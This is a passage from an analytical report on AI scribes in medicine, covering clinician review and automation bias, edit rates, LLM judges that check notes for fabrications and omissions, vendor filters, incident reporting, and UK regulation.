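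Review can work much better than this. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors are harder to spot in a language model's fluent prose than in a speech recogniser's output, where they often look wrong on the page, like the "dog fracture" in the Toronto test.

### Why plausible errors survive a reading

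Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and examine it too little. One of the clearest demonstrations is a mammography study described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In it, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of those ratings were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers judged 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers managed 82.3% with right ratings and 45.5% with wrong ones. Even the very experienced radiologists, who were looking directly at the image, got more than half of those cases wrong.

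In another experiment in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate regardless of the label. If the same is true of clinical notes, reminding clinicians that a machine wrote the draft won't help much, because any plausible text they read before forming their own view could mislead them.

Raka and colleagues argue that reviewing a note also uses different mental skills from writing one. A clinician who writes a note has to choose and order the facts, while a fluent draft is easy to accept quickly. People also remember information better when they produce it themselves, which may help explain why some clinicians in the Edinburgh review did not remember the patient at the next visit. Clinicians who remember less of a visit have less to check the draft against.

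In Davis, 94.7% of drafts had no serious error. A 2026 commentary in Medical Economics called this reassuring result "precisely the problem", because people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also warned of automation bias in its 2025 guidance on scribes.

Experiments on human readers don't really show that omissions are the hardest errors to spot. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians in the planted-error experiment caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The clinicians in Bedi's study, working alone, also did about equally well on omissions and unsupported sentences. Biro and colleagues had suspected that omissions were hardest to spot because they leave nothing on the page to notice. O'Kane and colleagues also suggest that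 omissions are hardest, as do Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*.

In both experiments, though, the readers could compare the draft with the original text. In a clinic, the original is a conversation that has ended. I suspect omissions are much harder to find when the reader depends on memory. An experiment could test this by giving half the clinicians the draft and a transcript of their own visit, and the other half only the draft.

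Repetition in notes may also hide some omissions. Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in a set of clinical notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. If a scribe drops a penicillin allergy from the allergy list but mentions it in the history, a clinician may remember seeing it and miss the omission. The next prescriber may look only at the list. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often human readers catch this kind of omission.

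### What edit rates can tell a hospital

Experiments are rare, but vendors can measure how much of each draft a clinician changes. The vendor in the Davis pilot added up the words that the physician inserted, replaced or deleted and divided the total by the length of the final note. Taylor and colleagues had this figure for 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 drafts (14.9%) unchanged.

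An untouched draft has an edit rate of 0% whether the scribe did well or the physician didn't read it. If serious errors were as common in the 143 untouched drafts as in the drafts that physicians graded (5.3%), about eight of the 143 would have entered the record with a serious error. If the physicians had read the untouched drafts and found nothing wrong, the number could be zero.

A high edit rate is also hard to interpret because the measure gives every word the same weight. In a 300-word note, correcting a dose from 10 mg to 5 mg changes one word, or 0.3%. Rewording a 60-word paragraph to suit the doctor's style could change 20% of the words without correcting an error. Physicians at Davis all used the same product, but the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. This range probably reflects physicians' habits and specialties as much as the quality of the drafts.

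British GPs reported a similar range of habits. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 41% of the GPs who used scribes said they corrected nearly all the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. These figures are self-reported, and GPs may be less diligent at the end of a long clinic than they believe.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of heavily edited and untouched notes over time, because changes could indicate that physicians are becoming less vigilant. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but a fall in editing after a software update could equally mean that the drafts had improved. A hospital could tell the difference by having someone compare a sample of untouched notes with the recordings.

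### Minutes saved and minutes needed

Few studies have measured how long review takes. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI-drafted reports on 24 cases as about equal to their own work, but did not report significant time savings because they were still responsible for checking everything. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies covering 146,000 patient conversations. The study found that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

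Raka and colleagues cite a study at five academic centres in which clinicians who adopted scribes saved 13 minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, this is a rough saving of 39 seconds per visit (13 × 60 ÷ 20). Checking every note against its transcript would have to add less time than that, on average, for the doctor to still save time.

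The unaided clinicians in Bedi's experiment spent 8.4 seconds checking per sentence of source text. The simulated visits in the collection they used average 52 sentences, so a full check of one visit would take 52 × 8.4 ≈ 437 seconds.

| | Per visit | Per day of 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Time the scribe saves | 39 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Time to check the note against the transcript | 7 minutes 17 seconds | 2 hours 26 minutes |

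The 8.4 seconds includes highlighting and editing, and a doctor who was at the visit might work faster. Even at four times the speed, the doctor would still need 109 seconds per visit. Real transcripts can also be much longer than simulated ones. The 45 real rehabilitation sessions that Hossain and colleagues used averaged 2,189 words each.

Clinicians in the five-centre study were presumably already doing some review, and the 13 minutes they saved already accounts for that time. A full check would replace this review, so not all of the seven minutes would be extra. But the extra time would still outweigh the saving unless the existing review took more than six and a half minutes per note. Physicians given Nabla in the Los Angeles trial averaged less than four minutes per note in total.

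Resident physicians, who are still in training, saved far more time in the same five-centre study, at 94 minutes per eight hours. Over 20 visits, that would be 4.7 minutes per visit, which is still less than a full check takes. Residents also have the least experience in judging whether a note is right.

A health system can't expect both the advertised time savings and a complete check of every note. In 39 seconds a doctor could check four or five sentences of the transcript, perhaps the ones about medicines and allergies. Or the doctor could fully check one randomly chosen note a day and keep nearly six of the 13 minutes.

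### Remedies for the reader

Linking each sentence of the draft to the matching audio would make particular statements much quicker to check. A clinician who doubted a dose could hear it in a few seconds. The link should go to the recording because the transcript may itself contain invented text. The vendor would therefore have to keep the audio at least until the clinician signs the note.

Clinicians have to doubt a sentence in the draft before they click its link to the audio, and a plausible fabrication gives them little reason to. Because a fabrication has no matching audio, software that always links to the nearest related remark could make it look supported. These links also don't help clinicians find omissions, because there is no sentence to click.

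Hossain and colleagues' method for correcting omissions lists the medical concepts in the transcript, finds those missing from the draft and tells a language model to add them, citing the lines where they came up. A clinician could use those citations to check the additions, but the team removed the citations before scoring the notes, so the results can't show whether they help a reader.

Several of the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed found that notes grew longer after clinicians adopted scribes. Shorter drafts would give clinicians less to read but would also leave more out, and omissions are already the most common error. It would be safer to cut irrelevant details, such as remarks about a family wedding, and put medicines, allergies, examination findings and the plan first, where a hurried reader will see them.

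Mandatory attestation, such as the confirmation of review that Ontario's auditors recommended, is the weakest of these remedies. The physicians who edited a flawed reply and left the error in could honestly have ticked such a box. Asking for a fact might do more good. For example, the software could ask which parts of the body the clinician examined and what dose they prescribed before the draft appears, then show any mismatch with the draft. The clinician would have to recall the visit before seeing the scribe's version, which fits Raka and colleagues' argument about writing and reviewing. This would use up some of the 39 seconds, and it needs a planted-error experiment before anybody relies on it.

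Raka and colleagues propose training in which students would see a simulated patient with a scribe running, then correct a draft containing planted errors that become subtler with practice. Students would also rate how confident they were of having caught everything and compare this with their actual score. These exercises should teach people what scribe errors look like, but I'm less sure that they would keep a doctor alert in the thirtieth ordinary note of the week, when the doctor doesn't know whether it contains an error.

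In Bedi's experiment, clinicians who saw software flags on suspicious passages highlighted 60.3% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% without flags, a difference that could be due to chance. Review took about the same time with or without flags. Clinicians changed 51% of the unsupported sentences that the software had flagged and 58% of those it had not, so flagging did not make them more likely to correct a sentence.

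## Tests of software that checks the notes

The usual tool for finding errors in a draft note is an LLM judge, which reads the note and the transcript and returns a verdict or a score. The cheapest judge that Fox and colleagues tested cost less than half a US cent per note, compared with the £5 per note that Asgari's team paid its doctors. A vendor could therefore run such a judge on every visit.

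A judge's instructions determine which errors it lets through. Fox and colleagues printed the full prompt for a judge that their company, Composo, uses in its own evaluations. In one of the prompt's examples, the doctor mentions only "the new medication" and the note says amitriptyline 50 mg every night, which the judge should flag. But the judge should accept standard medical phrasing. If the doctor said that the heart sounded clear, the note may say "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs". The note may also include stock denials of fever or chills if the doctor asked about general symptoms. These exemptions prevent many pointless flags, but an invented denial could pass under them, and a hurried clinician is likely to overlook the same kind of detail. The judge should also ignore omissions.

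### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-by-claim checker splits a note into single statements and looks up each one, so a clinician can see which statement failed, whereas a judge that reads the whole note gives one answer for perhaps 30 sentences. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a claim-by-claim checker for summaries of hospital stays. A language model splits the summary into statements and the patient's other notes into facts. For each statement, the software retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, and the model labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. One AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a ventilator. The nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the checker marked the claim as not supported.

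Splitting text into separate claims can create false ones. The model took a sentence that listed several tests and what they had ruled out, and extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that test can't show. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedScore* that existing checkers of this type are poorly suited to medical text because their developers have mostly tested them on objective, formulaic writing.

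To test their checker, Chung's team had three clinicians label each statement in summaries for 100 patients. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements. In the published results, which Fox and colleagues cite, the best version of the checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries. In an earlier version of the paper, the figure was 92.7%, and the highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues took this to suggest that the software was better at the task than an average clinician.

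The comparison favors the software because its labels were checked against clinicians' majority vote, which cancels out individual slips and is therefore easier to agree with than a single clinician. The two percentages also describe different units. The software's 92.7% is for whole sentences, on which clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. The clinicians' 88.5% is for single claims, on which the software scored 88.8%. If pairs of clinicians agree on 84.7% of sentences, each clinician will match a three-person majority about 92% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. The software therefore did about as well as one clinician on sentences.

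High agreement is also weak evidence that a checker catches fabrications, because most statements in a summary are true. In the paper's example summary, the checker found 27 of 30 claims supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have agreed with it 90% of the time. The clinicians' labels were least reliable for the statements that a fabrication checker is meant to find. When at least one clinician thought a statement in an AI-written summary was unsupported, agreement among the clinicians fell to between 31% and 34%, though selecting disputed statements is bound to lower the figure.

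For a scribe, the patient's record is the wrong source to check against. Much of what a patient says in a visit is new, so the checker would label many true statements "not addressed." It could also pass outdated statements. For example, the false statement at Davis that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin could look supported if the record listed that dose. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their checker treats the record as true and can't detect omissions.

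### Pairs of notes with one known error

Judges that compare the note with the transcript are closer to what is needed for checking a scribe. Fox and colleagues tested them in August 2026, in a companion paper to their census of three commercial scribes. They first needed notes whose errors they knew. Notes written by clinicians were unsuitable because language models compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the American ones 7.1. Some may have been deliberate, since clinicians, as Hossain and colleagues point out, leave out things they consider unimportant and write down things that nobody said aloud.

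Fox and colleagues used models to list the facts in each transcript and repair the note until it matched the list. They then copied the repaired note and put one error in the copy. This produced 500 pairs of flawed and clean notes, 495 of which went into the main analysis. The flawed note lacked a fact in 293 of those pairs, had an added statement in 95, and had an altered statement in 107. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

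The eight judge designs combined three two-way choices. The judge checked only whether the note was faithful to the transcript, or also whether it was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times with the answers combined. All eight designs used the same OpenAI model, with no allowance for reasoning before answering.

The team's main measure was the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Judges based on a Google model showed a similar gap.

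A hospital does not have a clean version of each note for comparison, so the share of notes that a judge flags when it reads each one alone is more useful. That share means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean notes that the judge flags.

| Method | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
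|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Single prompt that lists the facts first | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Pipeline that checks each fact separately | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |

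The yes-or-no judge in the second row seems to catch many omissions, but it also flagged a third of the error-free notes, so clinicians would soon learn to ignore it.

The results for fabrications are much better. The simple judge in the first row flagged 84% of the notes with added or altered content. With the Google model, the same prompt flagged 92.6% of them and only 2.7% of the clean notes. But planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. The team also ran its best design on 300 clinical texts, about half of which contained an error that physicians had labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the judge caught 51.3% of the texts with errors. This test was also harder because the judge had no transcript to compare the texts with.

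### Why a missing fact is hard to find

If a note lists an aspirin allergy, the judge can search the transcript for it, but nothing in the note prompts that search if the allergy has been left out. Fox and colleagues cite *AbsenceBench*, research outside medicine in which language models compared an original document with an edited copy and found insertions far more reliably than deletions. The proposed explanation is that these models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a deletion leaves no text to relate. The models did considerably better when markers showed where text had been deleted, but adding such markers to a clinical note would require already knowing what is missing.

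The judge missed most omissions even when told to report them. Composo's own prompt told it to ignore omissions, and with that prompt it caught 16.4% of them. The share fell to 13.1% when the team removed that line and rose to 25.6% when they explicitly instructed the judge to report omissions. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with all three versions. Letting the model reason at length improved its scores on both omissions and added content, so the gap between them remained.

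### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by asking the judge about each important fact separately instead of asking whether anything was missing. In their pipeline, one model first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without access to the note. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, leaving about 38 facts per consultation, and grades how serious it would be to omit each one. The judge then checks the note for each fact. If a critical fact is missing, the pipeline flags the note and identifies the fact.

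The rule about critical facts matters as much as the list. Flagging notes that contain too small a share of the facts works less well, because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes the share. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a held-out set of notes, the rule caught 20.6% of omissions, while a cut-off on the share caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

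The other successful method uses a single prompt that instructs the model to list the transcript's facts and check the note for each. The team got this prompt from software that rewrites prompts and keeps the better versions. It worked poorly until they allowed the model to reason. The model then gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any lower score. By majority vote over three runs, the single prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, including 58.9% of those missing a critical fact. The pipeline caught 24.6% and 39.7%, respectively. Fox and colleagues reported costs of 4.6 cents a note for the single prompt and 45 cents for the pipeline. The pipeline gives the clinician a specific fact to check, while the single prompt gives only a score, so the clinician has to reread a flagged note to find the problem.

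The pipeline uses much the same method the team used to build the benchmark, which could have given it an unfair advantage. A separate fact-listing method with its own prompts scored about as well on pairs, so the advantage probably doesn't come only from matching prompts. Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But Fox had designed the study, and no clinician outside the team has judged whether the removed facts belonged in the notes. The team also chose the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some of the results.

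Neither method can find an omission when the fact appears elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 such cases in the benchmark, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four, which is about what its false-alarm rate would produce by chance. In 55 of the 61 cases the team built in total, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where the next prescriber might not look, although a note that still contains the fact arguably has nothing missing. Checking each section separately might help, but the team has not tested it.

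The pipeline is also poor at detecting fabrications (0.661 in the table). An invented examination doesn't remove any facts from the note, so every fact on the list can still be present. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a faithfulness judge as well.

Software can also try to repair the omissions it finds. Hossain and colleagues' method for adding missing concepts raised the share of the clinician's content that the note contained by up to 7.08 percentage points. Longer notes tend to score better on this measure, but they give the clinician more to review.

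### How many flags would be right

How useful a flag is depends on how common the error is. In their census, Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, or 154 in every 1,000. At its benchmark rates, the single prompt would correctly flag about 57 of those 154 notes (0.369 × 154) and wrongly flag about 52 of the other 846 (0.062 × 846). Only about half of its flags would be right.

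The software would miss the other 97 omissions. These would be among the 891 unflagged notes, so an unflagged note would still have an 11% chance of containing an omission, only a little lower than the 15.4% chance for an unchecked note. A clinician who skims unflagged notes because the software has passed them could easily miss more omissions than before.

These benchmark figures are illustrative, because they did not hold on notes from real products. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error. Both methods caught more omissions than on the benchmark, but false alarms rose to 44.2% for the single prompt and 22.4% for the pipeline.

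| Method and source of the rates | Correct flags per 1,000 notes | False flags per 1,000 notes | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, benchmark | 57 | 52 | 52% |
| Pipeline, benchmark | 38 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt, real products' notes | 131 | 374 | 26% |
| Pipeline, real products' notes | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Single prompt, real products' notes, with a lower cut-off | 50 | 44 | 53% |

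Some of the flags counted as false alarms on real notes were probably correct. The census used a strict review standard, so a note with no verified error could still lack something important. The pipeline marked an average of two facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. But a clinician using the single prompt with its original cut-off would still see a flag on half of all notes. The lower cut-off fixes this, but the team chose it using the same 261 notes, so it may do worse on new ones. The false-alarm rate at the original cut-off also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so each hospital would have to set its own cut-off using notes it had already checked.

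The pipeline's flags on real notes were fairly specific. It flagged 45 notes that had an omission, and in 34 of them it identified a fact that matched one verified in the census, based on a rough comparison of the wording.

When fabrications are rare, most flags would be false, even with a much better judge. Suppose one note in 500 contains a dangerous fabrication, and a judge catches 92.6% of them and falsely flags 2.7% of other notes, as the Google model did with planted errors. In 1,000 notes, it would probably find both fabrications and raise about 27 false flags. Reviewing 29 notes instead of 1,000 would save a safety team a lot of work. But a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would get a flag about every other day, and roughly 14 of every 15 flags would be wrong.

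### Vendors' own filters

Some vendors run a checker before the clinician sees the draft. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a filter with two parts. A language model trained on more than 50,000 examples rates how well the conversation supports each claim in the draft. A second system then corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says they take Prozac and then corrects this to Lexapro, and the filter makes the same correction in the note.

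Abridge reports that its filter caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. The company advertises the filter as "6x more likely to find and fix hallucinations" than standard models, which misstates the result. The filter missed a sixth as many unsupported claims (3% instead of 18%), but it was only about 1.2 times as likely to catch one.

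Abridge's 97% detection rate is hard to interpret because the company gives no false-alarm rate. A filter that flagged every sentence would catch 100% of unsupported claims. False alarms could also do more harm in a filter that deletes text than in a judge that only warns the clinician, because deleting a true statement creates an omission, which clinicians and software both struggle to find. Abridge gives no results for omissions. The benchmark also used claims that the company had altered to make them unsupported, and these may be easier to catch than the scribe's own errors.

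The result also depends on what Abridge counts as unsupported. It sorts claims into five levels, from directly supported to contradicted, and accepts inferences that most clinicians would make with confidence. For example, if the conversation covers continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, Abridge accepts a reference to diabetes in the note even if nobody used the word. That inference is usually right, but doctors also prescribe metformin and monitor HbA1c for prediabetes, and a false diagnosis of diabetes was among the serious errors at Davis.

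Abridge cites more than a thousand hours of physicians' work on its filter, but no test by anyone outside the company. The Wisconsin trial used Abridge's scribe, but it did not compare notes with and without a filter. Other vendors have published error rates for their notes, but Fox and colleagues found that none of the evaluations they reviewed included the full prompts and rules used to produce the results. One vendor attributed much of the incompleteness it measured to its own evaluation model being too strict, which may be true, but nobody else can check it.

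This kind of filter changes the draft before the clinician sees it, so a hospital can't tell from the drafts it receives which fabrications or true statements the filter removed. The hospital could ask the vendor for the unfiltered and filtered versions of a few hundred drafts and have someone compare them with the recordings.

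## Incident reports and user feedback

Once a clinician has signed a false note, the error can be caught only if someone notices it later. Hospital staff usually tell the safety team about such errors through an incident report, a form for events that harmed a patient or could have done so. Some scribes' apps also let clinicians complain about a draft. Incident reports and in-app complaints have identified far fewer scribe errors than expected from audits of notes.

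### From the ward to a national database

Suppose the doctor in the hypothetical phone call signed the note that listed the patient's ramipril dose as 10 mg instead of 5 mg. Months later, another prescriber renews the prescription from that note. The patient goes into hospital for something else, gets dizzy on the doubled dose and falls. A nurse files a report in the hospital's system, choosing the category "fall" and describing what happened in a few sentences. Safety staff read the report, grade the harm and decide whether to investigate.

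The hospital may then send a copy of the incident report elsewhere. In Pennsylvania it would go to a statewide database, and in England local systems feed a national one, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service. American hospitals can also send reports to a patient safety organisation, which looks for patterns across reports from many hospitals. ECRI, a safety nonprofit, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices run one that has gathered more than 8 million reports.

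The nurse's report of the fall could be accurate without mentioning AI. To include the scribe's role, someone would have to connect the fall with the increased dose, trace that dose to the note, realise that no doctor had chosen to increase it, and find out that software had drafted the note. The doctor who signed the note is best placed to recognise the mistake, but may never hear about the fall.

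A doctor who reports a fabrication in a signed note is also reporting their own failure to catch it, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. According to TechTarget (2026), ECRI blames under-reporting in general on overly complex reporting systems and on workplaces where staff don't feel safe raising concerns. Failure to recognise and report harm ranks fifth among the top patient safety concerns for 2026 in ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*.

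### Pennsylvania's search

The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects Pennsylvania's incident reports, searched its database for events involving AI and published the results in October 2025 in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025). In a limited sample of reports, staff had mostly been using AI to predict when patients would get out of bed, interpret monitor data, read images and dictate notes. The reports came from small and large hospitals and many kinds of ward.

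In most of these events, AI had prevented or detected a problem. Software picked up significant findings that a person had missed on scans. It also warned staff that patients were about to leave their beds, though staff often couldn't reach them before they fell.

Very few reports described AI as a cause or contributing factor, and the agency gives no count. In one of its two examples, software misread an image. In the other, a new program for a monitoring device sent staff so many notifications that they were reportedly slow to spot an urgent finding. Neither involves a false statement in a note.

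The agency suspects that it missed some events. Reporters may not write "AI" or the name of the product, so an analyst searching for those terms would miss the report. Reporters may also not know that a piece of software uses AI, or that its design contributed to the event. A clinician may also follow a recommendation that nobody recognizes as wrong until much later.

All of these reasons apply to scribes, especially the last. Staff know that AI is involved when an alarm calls them to a bed or a program disagrees with the radiologist, but nothing about a fabricated allergy in the record shows them that AI was involved. The search is therefore decent evidence that Pennsylvania's hospitals seldom name AI as a cause, but it provides almost no evidence of how often scribes contribute to harm.

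The same newsletter describes a nurse who noticed that her pager was not receiving heart-monitor alarms for a patient with an abnormal rhythm. She sent test pages to the other nurses on the unit, found that their pagers weren't working either, and uncovered a hospital-wide fault that no other unit had noticed. Her report shows how well the system can work when one person becomes suspicious and has a quick way to check. A nurse who doubts a sentence in a signed note has no similarly quick test, and the recording may no longer exist.

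The agency now asks people reporting incidents to include the term "AI" or "artificial intelligence", the software's name, the full context, the contributing factors and the outcome. This should make searches more productive. It won't help with the ramipril case unless the nurse already knows about the scribe.

### The flags at MedStar and Duke

A hospital can avoid depending on the reporter's wording by adding a question about AI to its incident report form. Healthcare Innovation describes two health systems doing this. MedStar Health, where Ratwani works, lets staff indicate in the incident reporting system that AI may have caused a safety issue. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, was introducing a similar flag in March 2026.

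Ratwani called MedStar's version of the AI checkbox "a weak solution" that would not catch much. Staff may notice a problem but attribute it to something other than AI, and so leave the box unticked. The checkbox makes reports easier to find only if the reporter has recognised AI's part in the event, which is hard to do. Ratwani also said that MedStar's evaluations of scribes had found multiple errors in each encounter, so a low number of flagged reports there would not mean that the drafts were accurate.

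Besides the flag, Duke has a central inbox where staff can send problems that don't affect safety. Clinical reviewers who understand AI help to investigate some of the safety events, and could recognise a scribe error that the reporter had blamed on a careless colleague. They would probably find more of these errors if they also read a sample of unflagged reports about wrong medicines, allergies and diagnoses.

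A hospital could also have its reporting system, rather than the reporter, flag whether an AI scribe was involved. Record systems can show which notes began as scribe drafts, since the Wisconsin trial tracked the share of notes written that way. If a report concerned a wrong entry in a note, the reporting system could look up how the note was written. A flag would not prove that the scribe had caused the error, but the investigator would know to check.

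MedStar's longer-term plan relies less on reports. Ratwani wants to assess AI products repeatedly, much as the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, has hospitals test the safety warnings in their ordering systems. For a scribe, this could mean repeating a staged test every few months.

### What doctors at UCSF reported

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had a larger collection of complaints, because its scribe let physicians comment on a draft inside the app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments from outpatient visits recorded with Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. The physicians had chosen to use Abridge.

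The 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 encounters and left comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Only 55 physicians commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments, nearly a third.

The team sorted the comments with software that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning and groups similar comments together. They read the groups, removed 77 comments in groups that were uninformative, mostly positive or unrelated to safety, and sorted the remaining 390 again.

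| Group | Comments | Share of the 390 | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses or plans |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to the patient | 61 | 15.6% | Misspelled names, poor wording |
| Records of discussions | 59 | 15.1% | Missing points from talks about surgery, diagnoses or examination findings |
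| Misattribution | 37 | 9.5% | Statements assigned to the wrong person, wrong past diagnoses |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% | Text in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing or disorganised information |
| History, assessment and plan | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, issues that nobody had discussed |

Medication errors were the largest group. One complaint was that the scribe gave too little detail on how to taper a drug, which could cause serious harm if the drug is dangerous to stop suddenly. But the ranking depends heavily on who chose to send feedback. The sleep medicine group seems to come from a single specialist who commented often, so its size isn't evidence that the scribe was unusually bad at sleep medicine.

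The label "safety-related" is also broad, covering the missing phone number and text in the wrong section as well as wrong doses. The table has no separate group for fabrications. A language model's summaries mention invented details in several of the groups, so readers can't tell from the table what share of the complaints involved them.

Dai and colleagues also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some described invented or misrepresented diagnoses, examination findings, symptoms, dates, medication recommendations and billing details. Others thought the scribe prevented the slips they made when typing while listening. The complaints were very similar across vendors.

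The comments are much too sparse to give an error rate. At Davis, physicians who agreed to grade drafts found a problem in about 32% of them. At that rate, about 16,000 of UCSF's 50,123 drafts would have had a problem, and the 390 comments would cover one in 41 of those. About 2,700 drafts would have had a potentially serious error, nearly six times the number of comments of any kind. These figures are rough because the two groups of physicians may have used different products and worked in different specialties. But Davis asked its physicians about each draft, while UCSF relied on physicians to volunteer comments, which probably explains much of the difference.

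Dai and colleagues present the comments as signals that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are, and warn that a physician who left no comment may simply have corrected the error. They hope to build a system that detects such signals as they arrive. It would have to account for prolific commenters, because repeated complaints from one annoyed specialist could make a product appear to be failing.

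### How a comment differs from an incident report

| | Comment in the scribe's app | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Who can file it | A clinician who uses the scribe | Staff in any role |
| What prompts it | A draft that the clinician dislikes | Harm, or an event that could have caused harm |
| When | Usually soon after the visit | After somebody notices the event, perhaps years later |
| What the person must recognise | That the draft is wrong | That something went wrong and, for AI to be named, that the scribe contributed |
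| Number of visits behind the reports | Available from the scribe's logs | Usually unknown |

A user comment takes a few seconds to write and is linked to a particular visit, so comments are better than incident reports for learning what kinds of mistakes a product makes. A hospital that sees several complaints about tapering instructions in a month can raise them with the vendor before anyone gets hurt.

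A comment about a draft nearly always describes an error that the clinician caught. Clinicians don't comment on the fabrications they believe, which are the ones that matter most. A fall in comments after a software update could therefore mean that the scribe makes fewer errors or that clinicians catch fewer of them, and a fall in editing is ambiguous in the same way. Staff report errors that the first review missed mainly through incident reports, which can come from the pharmacist, nurse or other doctor who finds the error later.

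Comments left in the app's feedback box should also reach the hospital's safety team, which would not normally look there for patient-safety problems. UCSF's physicians used the same box to report both formatting problems and wrong doses. Adding one question, such as whether the error could have harmed the patient, would let the hospital forward the serious comments to the safety team.

### When the law requires a report

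Most of these reports are voluntary. The strongest legal duty to report falls on manufacturers of medical devices. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* sets out the British rules, which require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, investigate problems and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A serious incident is an event that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report concerns through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

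Many scribes fall outside this regime. According to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, a product's status depends on its intended purpose, which the regulator judges from the instructions, labelling and advertising. The guidance gives nine examples.

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
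| Drafts a letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

In the MHRA's own example, the two products that only summarise do exactly the same thing, but one becomes a device because of its advertising. This supports the Royal College of Physicians' (RCP) objection that similar technologies could face different regulation depending on how companies market them. A vendor could avoid the reporting duty partly by making modest claims, but a small-print disclaimer would not be enough, because the MHRA also looks at what the product and its promotional material offer.

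A scribe intended to suggest diagnoses is a medical device, but one intended only to summarise does not necessarily become a device if it invents a diagnosis. The MHRA says that unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", although it expects manufacturers to design their products to behave as described. Some scribes in the Bristol test added diagnoses that nobody had made, and such an addition is equally misleading to the next doctor who reads the note whether or not the scribe counts as a device.

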